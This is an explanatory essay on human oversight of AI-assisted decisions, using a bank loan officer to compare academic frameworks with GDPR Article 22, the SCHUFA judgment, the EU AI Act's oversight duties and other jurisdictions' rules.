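# Human judgement and accountability in the use of AI, and whether they need their own field of regulation

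## What people hand over to an AI system, and what a separate regulatory domain would mean

Banks, hospitals, employers and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help them make decisions that affect people. Often a person remains in the process to approve what the system recommends or watch what it does, and that person or their employer usually answers for the result. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, cites more than forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or some human part in them. Scholars disagree about how to regulate the handover, the point at which a person or organisation lets an AI system make a judgement or take an action that would otherwise have been left to a person. Some hold that the handover, and the supervision that goes with it, needs its own rules. Others think that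 the law already governing banks, hospitals and employers can deal with it, or that rules about human supervisors do harm.

### Judgement, authority and accountability

Suppose a bank buys an AI system that scores each loan application from 0 to 100 and recommends whether to lend or refuse. No decision takes effect until a loan officer signs it. The officer is allowed to open the applicant's file and to disagree with the recommendation. She has sixty applications to review in a seven-hour day, which leaves seven minutes for each. Applicants the bank turns down receive a letter with her name at the bottom.

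Before the bank bought the system, the officer did three things. She read the file and formed a view of whether the applicant would repay, which is judgement. Her signature granted or refused the loan, which is authority. If the loan went bad or the applicant complained, she had to answer for it, which is accountability. The system separates these three, starting with judgement. If she looks at the score before the file, or instead of it, the view the bank acts on is mostly no longer hers.

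Nothing happens without her signature, so she keeps what Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call formal authority, the right to decide. They distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, real authority depends on who holds the information, and overload and urgency are among the things that determine how much of it a subordinate has. An officer with seven minutes per file could plausibly lose it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument to AI: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep formal sign-off. Some of that authority presumably belongs to people the officer never meets, such as the vendor's engineers and whoever at the bank chose the cut-off score.

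A person can remain accountable for a decision after handing the judgement to an AI system. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. (Liability, the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, is one form it can take.) This definition does not require the actor to have formed the view themselves. The officer's manager can ask why she refused an applicant, and she will have to answer, even if she can truthfully say only that the system gave the applicant a score of 41.

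As a rough standard, Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person might legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The loan officer has the power, but she has only seven minutes, and she has the file but not the reasons behind the score. Crootof and colleagues add that responsibility can also fall on a person with no meaningful ability to affect the outcome.

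The bank could also have its credit staff write the lending rules and let software issue loans under them without a signature, which hands over authority and keeps most of the judgement. Or it could leave the officer's work unchanged and make the head of credit answer for every decision. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats authority as a matter of degree. In its approach, the weight given to a recommendation is decided separately from the recommendation itself, and should depend more on outside validation than on the system's declared confidence. The bank might then use the score to decide small loans, where years of repayment records support its accuracy, and only as advice on large ones.

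*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists authority, responsibility and accountability separately among the things that a delegation transfers from one party to another. If Bovens is right about what accountability involves, it is the only one of the three that must go to a person or an organisation, because a scoring system has no job, money or reputation to lose.

### In the loop, on the loop, and limits set in advance

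*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives two reasons for having a person in an automated process. The person can notice and correct misbehaviour, and will bear the consequences of mistakes. A loan officer's signature makes her accountable whether or not she reads what she signs. Correction is harder to ensure and depends partly on her position in the decision process.

Writers usually describe a person's role in an automated process as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without them, and on the loop if it runs by itself but they can stop it or change the result. A bank officer who must sign each decision is therefore in the loop, however routine the signing. If the bank changed one setting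 so that every decision went out at five o'clock unless she had stopped it, she would be on the loop, even though her files and screen were the same. An influential scale of automation levels puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, which Baum and Laux argue obscures a difference in kind between requiring her approval and allowing her a veto.

People on the loop can act at different times. An overseer, the person assigned to check, correct or stop a system, may watch decisions before they take effect. She may instead review last week's decisions and adjust the cut-off for next week, though this does not help last week's applicants. Or someone may set limits in advance, such as never letting the system decide alone on a loan above a certain sum. Baum and Laux count advance limits as supervision, rather than just design, only if the person can review how the system has behaved and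 revise them. They suggest that such limits may remain workable where systems act too fast and too often for anyone to review each action.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. Being in the loop does not by itself make the loan officer an overseer. If she clicks "approve" on every file, she is a necessary part of the process but may not meet the definition. Baum and Laux read the human oversight article of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, as requiring an overseer in their sense. The same person can hold both roles, but she is then checking a process she is part of, and they recommend a second reviewer elsewhere in the organisation who looks at patterns across many decisions.

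They also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. An officer who learned the trade by reading files probably could. One who has spent five years reading scores may have come to see applicants in the score's terms. In that case, she draws on the score even when she rejects the system's recommendation. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose idea of a dangerous patient similarly came from using an early-warning system. The example is conceptual, and they leave measuring the effect to others.

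Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" more broadly, for any individual involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, whether or not the person is effective. This includes people whom Baum and Laux would place "on the loop". Crootof and colleagues also point out that whether someone is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. A lift has nobody in the loop if its task is to move between floors, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop. Likewise, the loan officer is in the loop of the lending decision but outside the process that produces the score.

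### How much the person's answer can change

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, examine how far a person's input can change the output. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with whatever answer it gets. In their model, the program is the AI system together with the procedure around it, and the human is the oracle, a function *f* that turns questions into answers. They do not assume that the human is right, or even consistent from one day to the next.

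A question to the human counts as a "real query" only if the answer can change the set of outputs the computation can still produce. Halting the machine does not count as an output. Set-ups fall into three types according to how many real queries they contain. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate these with a route planner, and the bank's versions are added for comparison.

| Set-up | Real queries | Route planner | Bank |
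|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or ignores a single route | The officer signs the recommendation or withholds her signature |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, whose answer is the output | The driver picks from several routes | The officer sees the score and chooses to lend or refuse |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The driver wants to visit a sibling, and the planner asks about dates, luggage and company as it works | The system asks the officer about gaps in the file, and each question depends on her last answer |

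In the paper's mathematical terms, trivial monitoring gives a total function that does not depend on the human, endpoint action is a many-one reduction, and involved interaction is a Turing reduction. A long questionnaire is not enough by itself for full involvement. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed beforehand are equivalent to a single choice at the end among 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) options. The questionnaire is the better design because no human could use a list that long, but it gives the human little more influence over the computation than the single choice would.

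The two analyses disagree about an officer who can only sign or decline to sign. Baum and Laux consider her in the loop because no decision takes effect without her, while Chiodo and colleagues consider her a trivial monitor because she contributes nothing to the decision's content. Each classification captures something true about her role, but a law based on only one would treat her differently from a law based on the other.

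A set-up can also decay in use. Suppose the officer is free to lend or refuse but in practice approves every score above 60 and refuses the rest. She has turned her one real choice into a rule that the machine could have applied itself. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA case this way. SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, sold repayment scores to banks, which then made the lending decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score could itself amount to an automated decision, given how heavily the banks relied on it. Chiodo and colleagues attribute the decay to automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight. They think involved interaction would have prevented it, because an official cannot just approve the machine's output when asked a question that has no yes-or-no answer. This is a conjecture, and a tired officer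 could answer questions about the relevance of a postcode as mechanically as she signs forms. Chiodo and colleagues themselves concede that many small interactions can hide superficial engagement.

Involved interaction makes responsibility harder to assign, even when it works. Each real query exposes a piece of the computation in terms that a human can follow, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones with a record of questions and answers between them. But the questions also change how the human sees the case, and the answers change what the system does next, so if the loan goes wrong, a complete log may still not show whose contribution caused it. In the simpler set-ups, the human contribution is easy to find because there is only one signature, but the reasoning behind the score stays hidden. Chiodo and colleagues describe this trade-off between technical explainability and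 the attribution of legal responsibility as unavoidable.

Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" seems too strong. The argument is based on how the set-ups are structured and uses no data from working systems. A bank, for example, could avoid the trade-off by scoring applicants with a published table of points for income and years at one address, and having one officer sign the decision. Anyone could then explain the decision and find the person who made it. The trade-off is more plausible for opaque systems, where questioning the human is a main way to find out how the system works.

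Finding the human who signed is also different from finding who was at fault. Chiodo and colleagues accept this and warn against making the human a scapegoat in any of the set-ups. For involved interaction, they suggest that courts borrow from British asbestos cases. Doctors could not establish which employer's fibres had given a worker the deadly disease mesothelioma, so the courts held employers liable if they had materially increased the risk, and sometimes divided the damages by length of exposure.

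### What would make the handover a domain of its own

A separate regulatory domain would first need a legally defined object, as banking law has lenders and loans and data protection law has personal data. A law on handovers to AI systems would have to define a handover precisely enough for a bank to know whether it had made one. Such a definition is hard to write. Crootof and colleagues find lawmakers using definitions built around the individual decision, and complain that these leave out the people who designed the system and chose its data. A definition built on real queries would catch token supervision, but Chiodo and colleagues admit that it is technically difficult to prove which set-up a given system has.

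The domain would also need duties that exist because of the handover. A bank must lend responsibly with or without AI, so that duty belongs to banking law. A duty to give the loan officer enough time and information to disagree with an AI system's score arises only because the bank has let the system form the judgement. Similarly, Crootof and colleagues note that regulators could require designers of self-driving cars to build in alerts and enough time for the driver to assess the situation before taking control.

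A compliance test suited to the handover would check whether the supervision works, for instance by adding files with known errors to the officer's queue and counting how many she catches. A signature on every file proves only that somebody was present. The right pass mark is an open question, and Baum and Laux note that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

The last possible element is a regulator that deals only with the handover. Someone could accept a defined object of regulation, specific duties and specific tests without accepting a separate regulator, because the banking supervisor could enforce the duties in banks and the medical device regulator could do so in hospitals. Crootof and colleagues take their examples of successful regulation from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, which already have their own regulators.

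There are four main positions on these choices. Crootof and colleagues argue that people and machines working together raise problems of their own, which need distinct regulatory interventions aimed at the whole system. Defenders of existing rules argue that organisations and their existing sector regulators can arrange the right supervision for each setting. Critics of oversight requirements argue that such rules give false comfort and put the blame on the wrong person. *Humans Outside the Loop* therefore proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Those who argue from human dignity believe that a person should make certain decisions about other people, however accurate the machine is.

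## What the law now requires of the human in an AI-assisted decision

If the bank in the example were in the European Union, two laws would apply to the loan officer's part in its decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so the officer's involvement can determine whether the restriction applies. The AI Act covers credit scoring systems even when a person makes the final decision, and requires the system's maker and the bank to arrange for someone to oversee the system. The GDPR's rule has applied since 2018, but the AI Act's oversight duties will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, because EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026.

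### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held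 that a national law authorising automated decisions must secure those rights too.

A human can therefore be involved at two points. An officer who takes part before the decision can keep it outside Article 22. If nobody takes part, an applicant may be able to ask for a person to review a refusal after the system has issued it. The article does not define how much the officer must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities partly addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2018, which require the oversight to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

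The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ appealed. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether calculating the score itself counted as an automated decision.

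The CJEU applied three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, and the judges found the word broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. Second, the decision had to rest solely on automated processing, which it did because SCHUFA generated the score automatically. Third, the decision had to affect the person significantly. Here the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself a decision where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, and that the company producing it needs one of the three exceptions.

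The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the logic of its score, and the bank could not have explained it because lenders generally do not have that information.

The judgment rests on how banks behaved overall, not on how individual officers handled their files. This makes the rule hard to evade by having officers sign off on decisions, but it is a rough test of human judgement, because officers who study every file and agree with an accurate score would produce the same pattern of refusals as officers who never open one. "Almost all cases" was a finding about these lenders, and the CJEU set no minimum percentage at which reliance on a score becomes too heavy.

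It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to a bank that runs its own scoring system. The judges were concerned about a gap that arose because one company produced the score and another used it. The bank in the example does both, so it cannot point to somebody else's decision. A court would have to decide whether the bank's own decision was solely automated, which would probably require looking at what the officer does in her seven minutes.

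### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of digital reforms. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception by letting a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. A bank, for example, could automate its small loans without explaining why its officers could no longer handle them. EDRi warns that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The warning comes from an opponent of the change, but the looser test would clearly give companies more room to automate.

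The member states seem to have been less keen. They negotiate through the Council of the EU, which shares law-making with the European Parliament. An early Council draft appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later draft, which restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, in the explanatory recitals. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will start once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two sides adopt an amendment, Article 22 keeps the wording that the CJEU interpreted.

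### What the AI Act asks of the system's maker

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or the administration of justice. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers. The Act divides these duties between a provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

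Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI in regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Its preamble attributes the heavy compliance burden partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national enforcement. The law did not change the wording of the human oversight duties, but it softened a general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were AI literate, and must now take measures to support that literacy.

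Those duties begin with *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

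The fourth paragraph of Article 14 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect anomalies and malfunctions. The loan officer might need to know, for instance, that the score is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country.
- (b) Remain aware of possible automation bias, which the clause mentions by name, particularly with systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.
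- (c) Interpret the output correctly, taking account of the tools available for this. The officer should be able to tell whether a score of 41 is a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

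Clause (b) covers awareness only. An officer who has read a warning about automation bias may still approve a bad recommendation because of that bias. Clauses (d) and (e) cover powers that she may never use. In the preprint *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026), the founder of a compliance consultancy, reads Article 14 as requiring a human who can override the system, not one who is merely present. Bauer also cites draft Commission guidelines, open for comment until June 2026, under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

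For most systems, Article 14 leaves open whether a person approves each decision or watches and steps in. It is stricter about remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, both people are in the loop. Separate checks stop one reviewer from deferring to the other, but both may still accept the match because they trust the system.

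The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. In these settings, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What the AI Act asks of the organisation using it

The bank's own duties are mainly in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk of the kind the Act defines, suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people,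 the deployer must also tell those people that it is using the system.

The bank remains free to decide how to use its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures. The article sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases. Sixty files a day might breach the duty to give the officer "necessary support", but someone would have to argue that it does. Under a special rule for financial institutions, the bank fulfils the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

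Article 26 separately prohibits law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the output of a biometric identification system used on recorded material. This prohibition applies even where national or EU law exempts them from the two-person check.

Before first using the score, the bank would also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, imposes this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. The assessment must identify who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed, and describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight. Unless an exemption applies, the deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that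 enforces the Act. The authority therefore receives a description of the officer's role before she starts work. The deployer must update this description if it considers it outdated, but the article does not require a record of how well she performed.

A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the bank bought a general-purpose chatbot for drafting letters and later used it to score loan applicants. Under Article 25, the bank would take on the provider's duties, including the duty to design the system so that people can oversee it. The chatbot's original maker would normally have to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out converting the chatbot into a high-risk system.

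The two EU laws can thus apply differently to the same officer's work. If she reads the files and often reaches her own view, the bank's decisions probably fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act's duties still apply because the system helps to make those decisions. If she signs whatever the system recommends, Article 22 may apply as well. Applicants could then have a right to human review because the officer did not meaningfully review their cases.

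### Rules outside the EU

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act generally permits solely automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act's approach broadly resembles the conditional permission that EDRi opposes in the Commission's proposal.

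The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers may make regulations describing cases that do or do not qualify. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, had already advised in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. An officer who routinely applies the recommendation does not meet that standard, even if she is entitled to reject it.

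California has written a similar idea into binding rules. In September 2025 the state approved regulations by its privacy agency on automated decision-making technology, meaning technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations count a person as involved only if they meet three conditions:

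- they know how to interpret and use the output
- they review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- they have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

By this standard, a reviewer who looked only at a score would not count as involved, however senior she was. The test is more exact than the GDPR's, and unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, it depends on what the reviewer does as well as what she is able to do. But it omits time, which Crootof and colleagues include in their standard for when a person might legitimately bear responsibility. For its reviewers to qualify, a business would have to give them enough time to read the relevant information, but the regulations leave the business to work out how much.

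South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. It places safety and transparency duties on operators of "high-impact" AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a contributor's article rather than a legal analysis. The Act also requires these operators to have people manage and supervise the system. Malaysia has so far only proposed a right to human review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the machine.

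The same article describes Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, as going furthest, because it bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that oversee and control AI. From this, it concludes that a company might break the law by letting its staff rely on AI so much that their judgement weakens. This is a bold reading, because a gradual loss of skill has no obvious date or culprit, which makes it harder for an inspector to identify than a disabled override.

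### Ability to intervene and evidence of success

Under the EU, UK and Californian rules, it matters whether a person can change the result. The rules differ mainly in what else they require of that person. None of the provisions described here expressly requires an organisation to show how many of the AI system's errors its overseers catch, or whether their overrides improve decisions.

Some of them could support a demand for such evidence. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and the provider must demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. An authority could argue that a provider that has never tested its system with overseers has done little to demonstrate conformity. The GDPR likewise requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance with its basic principles, so a bank that claims its officers take part in decisions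 might have to produce some evidence that they do. But a regulator would have to make these arguments, and a court might reject them.

The SCHUFA judgment comes closest to a test of results, because it depended on what banks did with low scores. But it concerns how much a score influences decisions, not how good a human's corrections are. A loan officer who reversed every tenth recommendation at random would have plenty of influence, but would make the bank's lending worse if the system was usually right.

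Bauer argues that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the deployer assigned an overseer and trained her, and that procedure is poor evidence of whether she can override the system. This fits the documents the AI Act requires, but a regulator could learn more by having the bank test the officer with planted errors. The obstacle is that the Act does not prescribe such a test or set a pass mark.

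In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies how companies should meet the oversight duty or how anyone will enforce it. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, since the Act lets national authorities demand proof of conformity. The complaint about method is fairer, though the technical standards whose delay helped to cause the postponement could supply a method before December 2027. But if those standards cover only interface features and training records, a provider could meet them without anyone checking whether a loan officer with seven minutes per file notices a wrong score.

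## The case for regulating the human and the machine as one system

Most of the rules described so far concern one person's part in one decision, such as whether the loan officer could have changed the result. Crootof and colleagues think this focus is too narrow. They argue that a person and an AI system working together form a new entity with its own faults, and that the law should regulate that entity, including the organisation around it. They take no collective position on which decisions should go to machines. Price expects medical AI to do a lot of good, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make horrific mistakes. But they agree that lawmakers who put people and machines together usually do it badly.

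### Laws that already put people in the loop or push them out

Much of the law that determines whether a person is in the loop was not written for that purpose. Two international road traffic conventions, from 1949 and 1968, may require a human in the loop for self-driving cars because they require every moving vehicle to have a driver. Colorado, by contrast, deliberately requires human review when a government agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision.

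Other laws give organisations a reason to keep a person involved. Under a 2016 American statute, software that advises a clinician often does not need approval as a medical device if the clinician can review the basis for its advice. Duke University's team worked with officials to make sure its alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, qualified. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives a bank a similar reason to keep its loan officer.

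The law can also reduce human involvement, sometimes by not requiring it. No rule requires a person to approve each trade made by high-speed trading software, so firms that profit from trading in millionths of a second leave people out. Malpractice law might eventually have a similar effect in medicine. If following an algorithm becomes the accepted standard of care, a doctor who departs from it risks being sued. Crootof and colleagues found no law that bans human involvement, though one scholar had proposed such bans for some circumstances.

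They complain that these rules rarely specify the person's role or what they need to perform it. Liability for self-driving cars shows how this can go wrong. A split-second emergency is the worst time for a driver to take over, but a manufacturer has a reason to hand over control at that moment if courts tend to blame whoever was driving. American road safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before a crash. Crootof and colleagues suggest that the purpose may have been to shift the blame, but the finding establishes only the timing.

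### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 Paul Fitts, who was studying air traffic control, listed what humans do well and what machines do well. Such lists became known as "MABA-MABA" lists, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They are often accurate. Machines are good at repetitive work, for example, and people are better at improvising.

The "MABA-MABA trap" is to assume that combining a human and a machine gives the strengths of both. The bank's score treats similar applicants alike, but it may not reflect that one applicant's income fell because she was on parental leave. A loan officer could notice this and correct the score. But she has only seven minutes, so she could also miss it, and then reject the next applicant over an untidy form. The bank would then lose the score's consistency without benefiting from her knowledge of context.

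Lawmakers make this mistake for understandable reasons. A named person is easy to regulate, and the human strengths they hope to add are real. Adding a person may even help. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers helped. But a process is still bad if 44 per cent of its accusations are wrong. To settle a lawsuit, Michigan promised to involve a person in every fraud decision, which would not by itself fix the errors that reviewers had been missing.

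### Failures that neither part has alone

In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain often used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed different stations to take over the steering. The display showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had it. The captain had good reason to distrust the software, but using manual mode helped cause the collision.

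The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed almost half a billion dollars to building a modified version of the same system and installing it on its destroyers, though it later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls. Crootof and colleagues see a similar pattern in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 Max crashes, where operators got the early blame for failures that were partly due to design and training. None of these disasters involved a modern AI system. Because they are well-known cases chosen to make a point, they show that such failures happen but not how often.

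An organisation can also make the combination fail even when the screen and the training are good. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs. Appriss, which makes it, insists that its risk score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis. A doctor is free to overrule the score, but she has a strong reason not to, because she risks prosecution if she prescribes to a patient with a high score. Researchers worry that the tool wrongly flags some cancer patients as shopping around for drugs.

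The bank could create the same problem by disciplining officers for bad loans they approved against the score, but not for following a score that was wrong. A better screen would not help, because the officer would already know the score was wrong. This is the best reason to include the employer in the regulated system, along with the person and the software.

### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

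Before lawmakers can regulate the whole system, they have to decide what the person in it is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, and one person can have several at once. The last column of the table applies each role to the loan officer.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What the loan officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch errors, adjust for unusual cases or counter bias | Time, the full file and the power to change the result |
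| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | A way to notice the breakdown and a procedure for lending without the score |
| Justification | Give reasons that make the decision acceptable | The reasons behind the score, but not necessarily the power to change it |
| Dignity | Treat the person affected as a person | Contact with the applicant, or at least attention to their circumstances |
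| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Enough control to make this fair |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | Only to be there |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A limit on how many files she handles |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A job |
| Interface | Help people to use the system or understand its results | The ability to enter applicants' details and explain the result |

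The list includes bad reasons as well as good ones. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop are currently stand-ins. They also warn that professionals may defend their jobs by claiming to catch errors. A more accurate system might be a better way to prevent errors, and if the real aim is to protect jobs, people should be able to debate that openly.

A rule that does not name the role is hard to test. Suppose an inspector finds that the bank's officer reversed three of the sixty recommendations she saw that day. If her role is correction, the inspector needs to know whether those three were wrong, and how many wrong ones she let through. If her role is to justify decisions, the number of reversals hardly matters, and the inspector should read her letters to see whether an applicant could understand them. If her role is to add friction, sixty decisions might count as a success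 because the software alone could have made thousands. A bank that never had to name her role could pick whichever measure made it look best.

Naming the role makes a test possible, but not necessarily easy. The bank can count how many planted errors she catches, but it would struggle to measure whether she protects applicants' dignity or whether her idea of fairness is the right one. Crootof and colleagues raised this problem about the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, whose oversight rule they read as mixing correction with dignity. They thought checking whether overseers protected fundamental rights might be "nearly impossible". The final Act keeps the same broad aims.

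### What a law on these lines would contain

Crootof and colleagues work through an example in which a regulator wants a person to prevent false arrests based on facial recognition. The regulator would first identify the person's role, which here is mainly to correct the system, and then look at the law that already applies to the police. It could let the police buy only systems that meet a minimum standard of accuracy and have passed tests with human users. It could also set rules on the reviewers' training and job security, and require reports, tests or audits before and during use. Crootof and colleagues do not draft a statute, and they doubt that these measures would address the wider worry about how much power the technology gives the police.

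Applied to the bank, a similar law might contain these duties:

- The vendor and the bank state in writing what the officer is there to do.
- Before the bank starts using the system, they test the score, the screen and the officer together, with realistic files and a realistic workload.
- The bank gives her enough time and training, and does not punish reasonable overrides.
- The bank has a plan for when the score fails.
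- The bank records the errors she catches and those found later, and changes the arrangement if it is not working.
- One of the two companies answers for how well the whole arrangement works.

The last duty responds to another criticism of the draft AI Act, that it split duties between provider and user and left nobody responsible for the human and the machine together. The draft also did not require users to train their overseers. The final Act addresses training but still divides the duties, so when errors get through, a vendor with a usable screen and a bank with a trained officer could each blame the other.

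This position accepts three of the four elements of a separate domain: a legally defined object, which is the whole human-machine system, specific duties, and specific tests. Crootof and colleagues do not ask for a new regulator, and the agencies they use as models all exist already. They want lawmakers to treat human-machine systems as a distinct subject, but they say that no single set of rules will suit every setting, so the rules could differ by sector.

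### Keeping track as the arrangement changes

*Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025, revised March 2026) argues that categories such as "in the loop" go out of date as systems are updated and gradually given more to do. It replaces them with three continuous scales: who decides, how far the process runs without people, and who answers for the outcome.

Suppose the bank first uses the score only as advice. Six months later it lets the software approve small loans by itself. Then the vendor adds written explanations, and officers start pasting them into their letters. On Engin's scales, the software has gained authority to decide and runs more of the process alone. It has also gained what Engin calls "reasoning authority", because people accept its reasoning as well as its conclusions. Yet the head of credit still answers for everything, and the officer's job description has not changed.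 The framework is meant to expose this kind of mismatch. It also treats a simultaneous shift on all three scales as a warning sign, because it might mean that nobody is checking each one separately.

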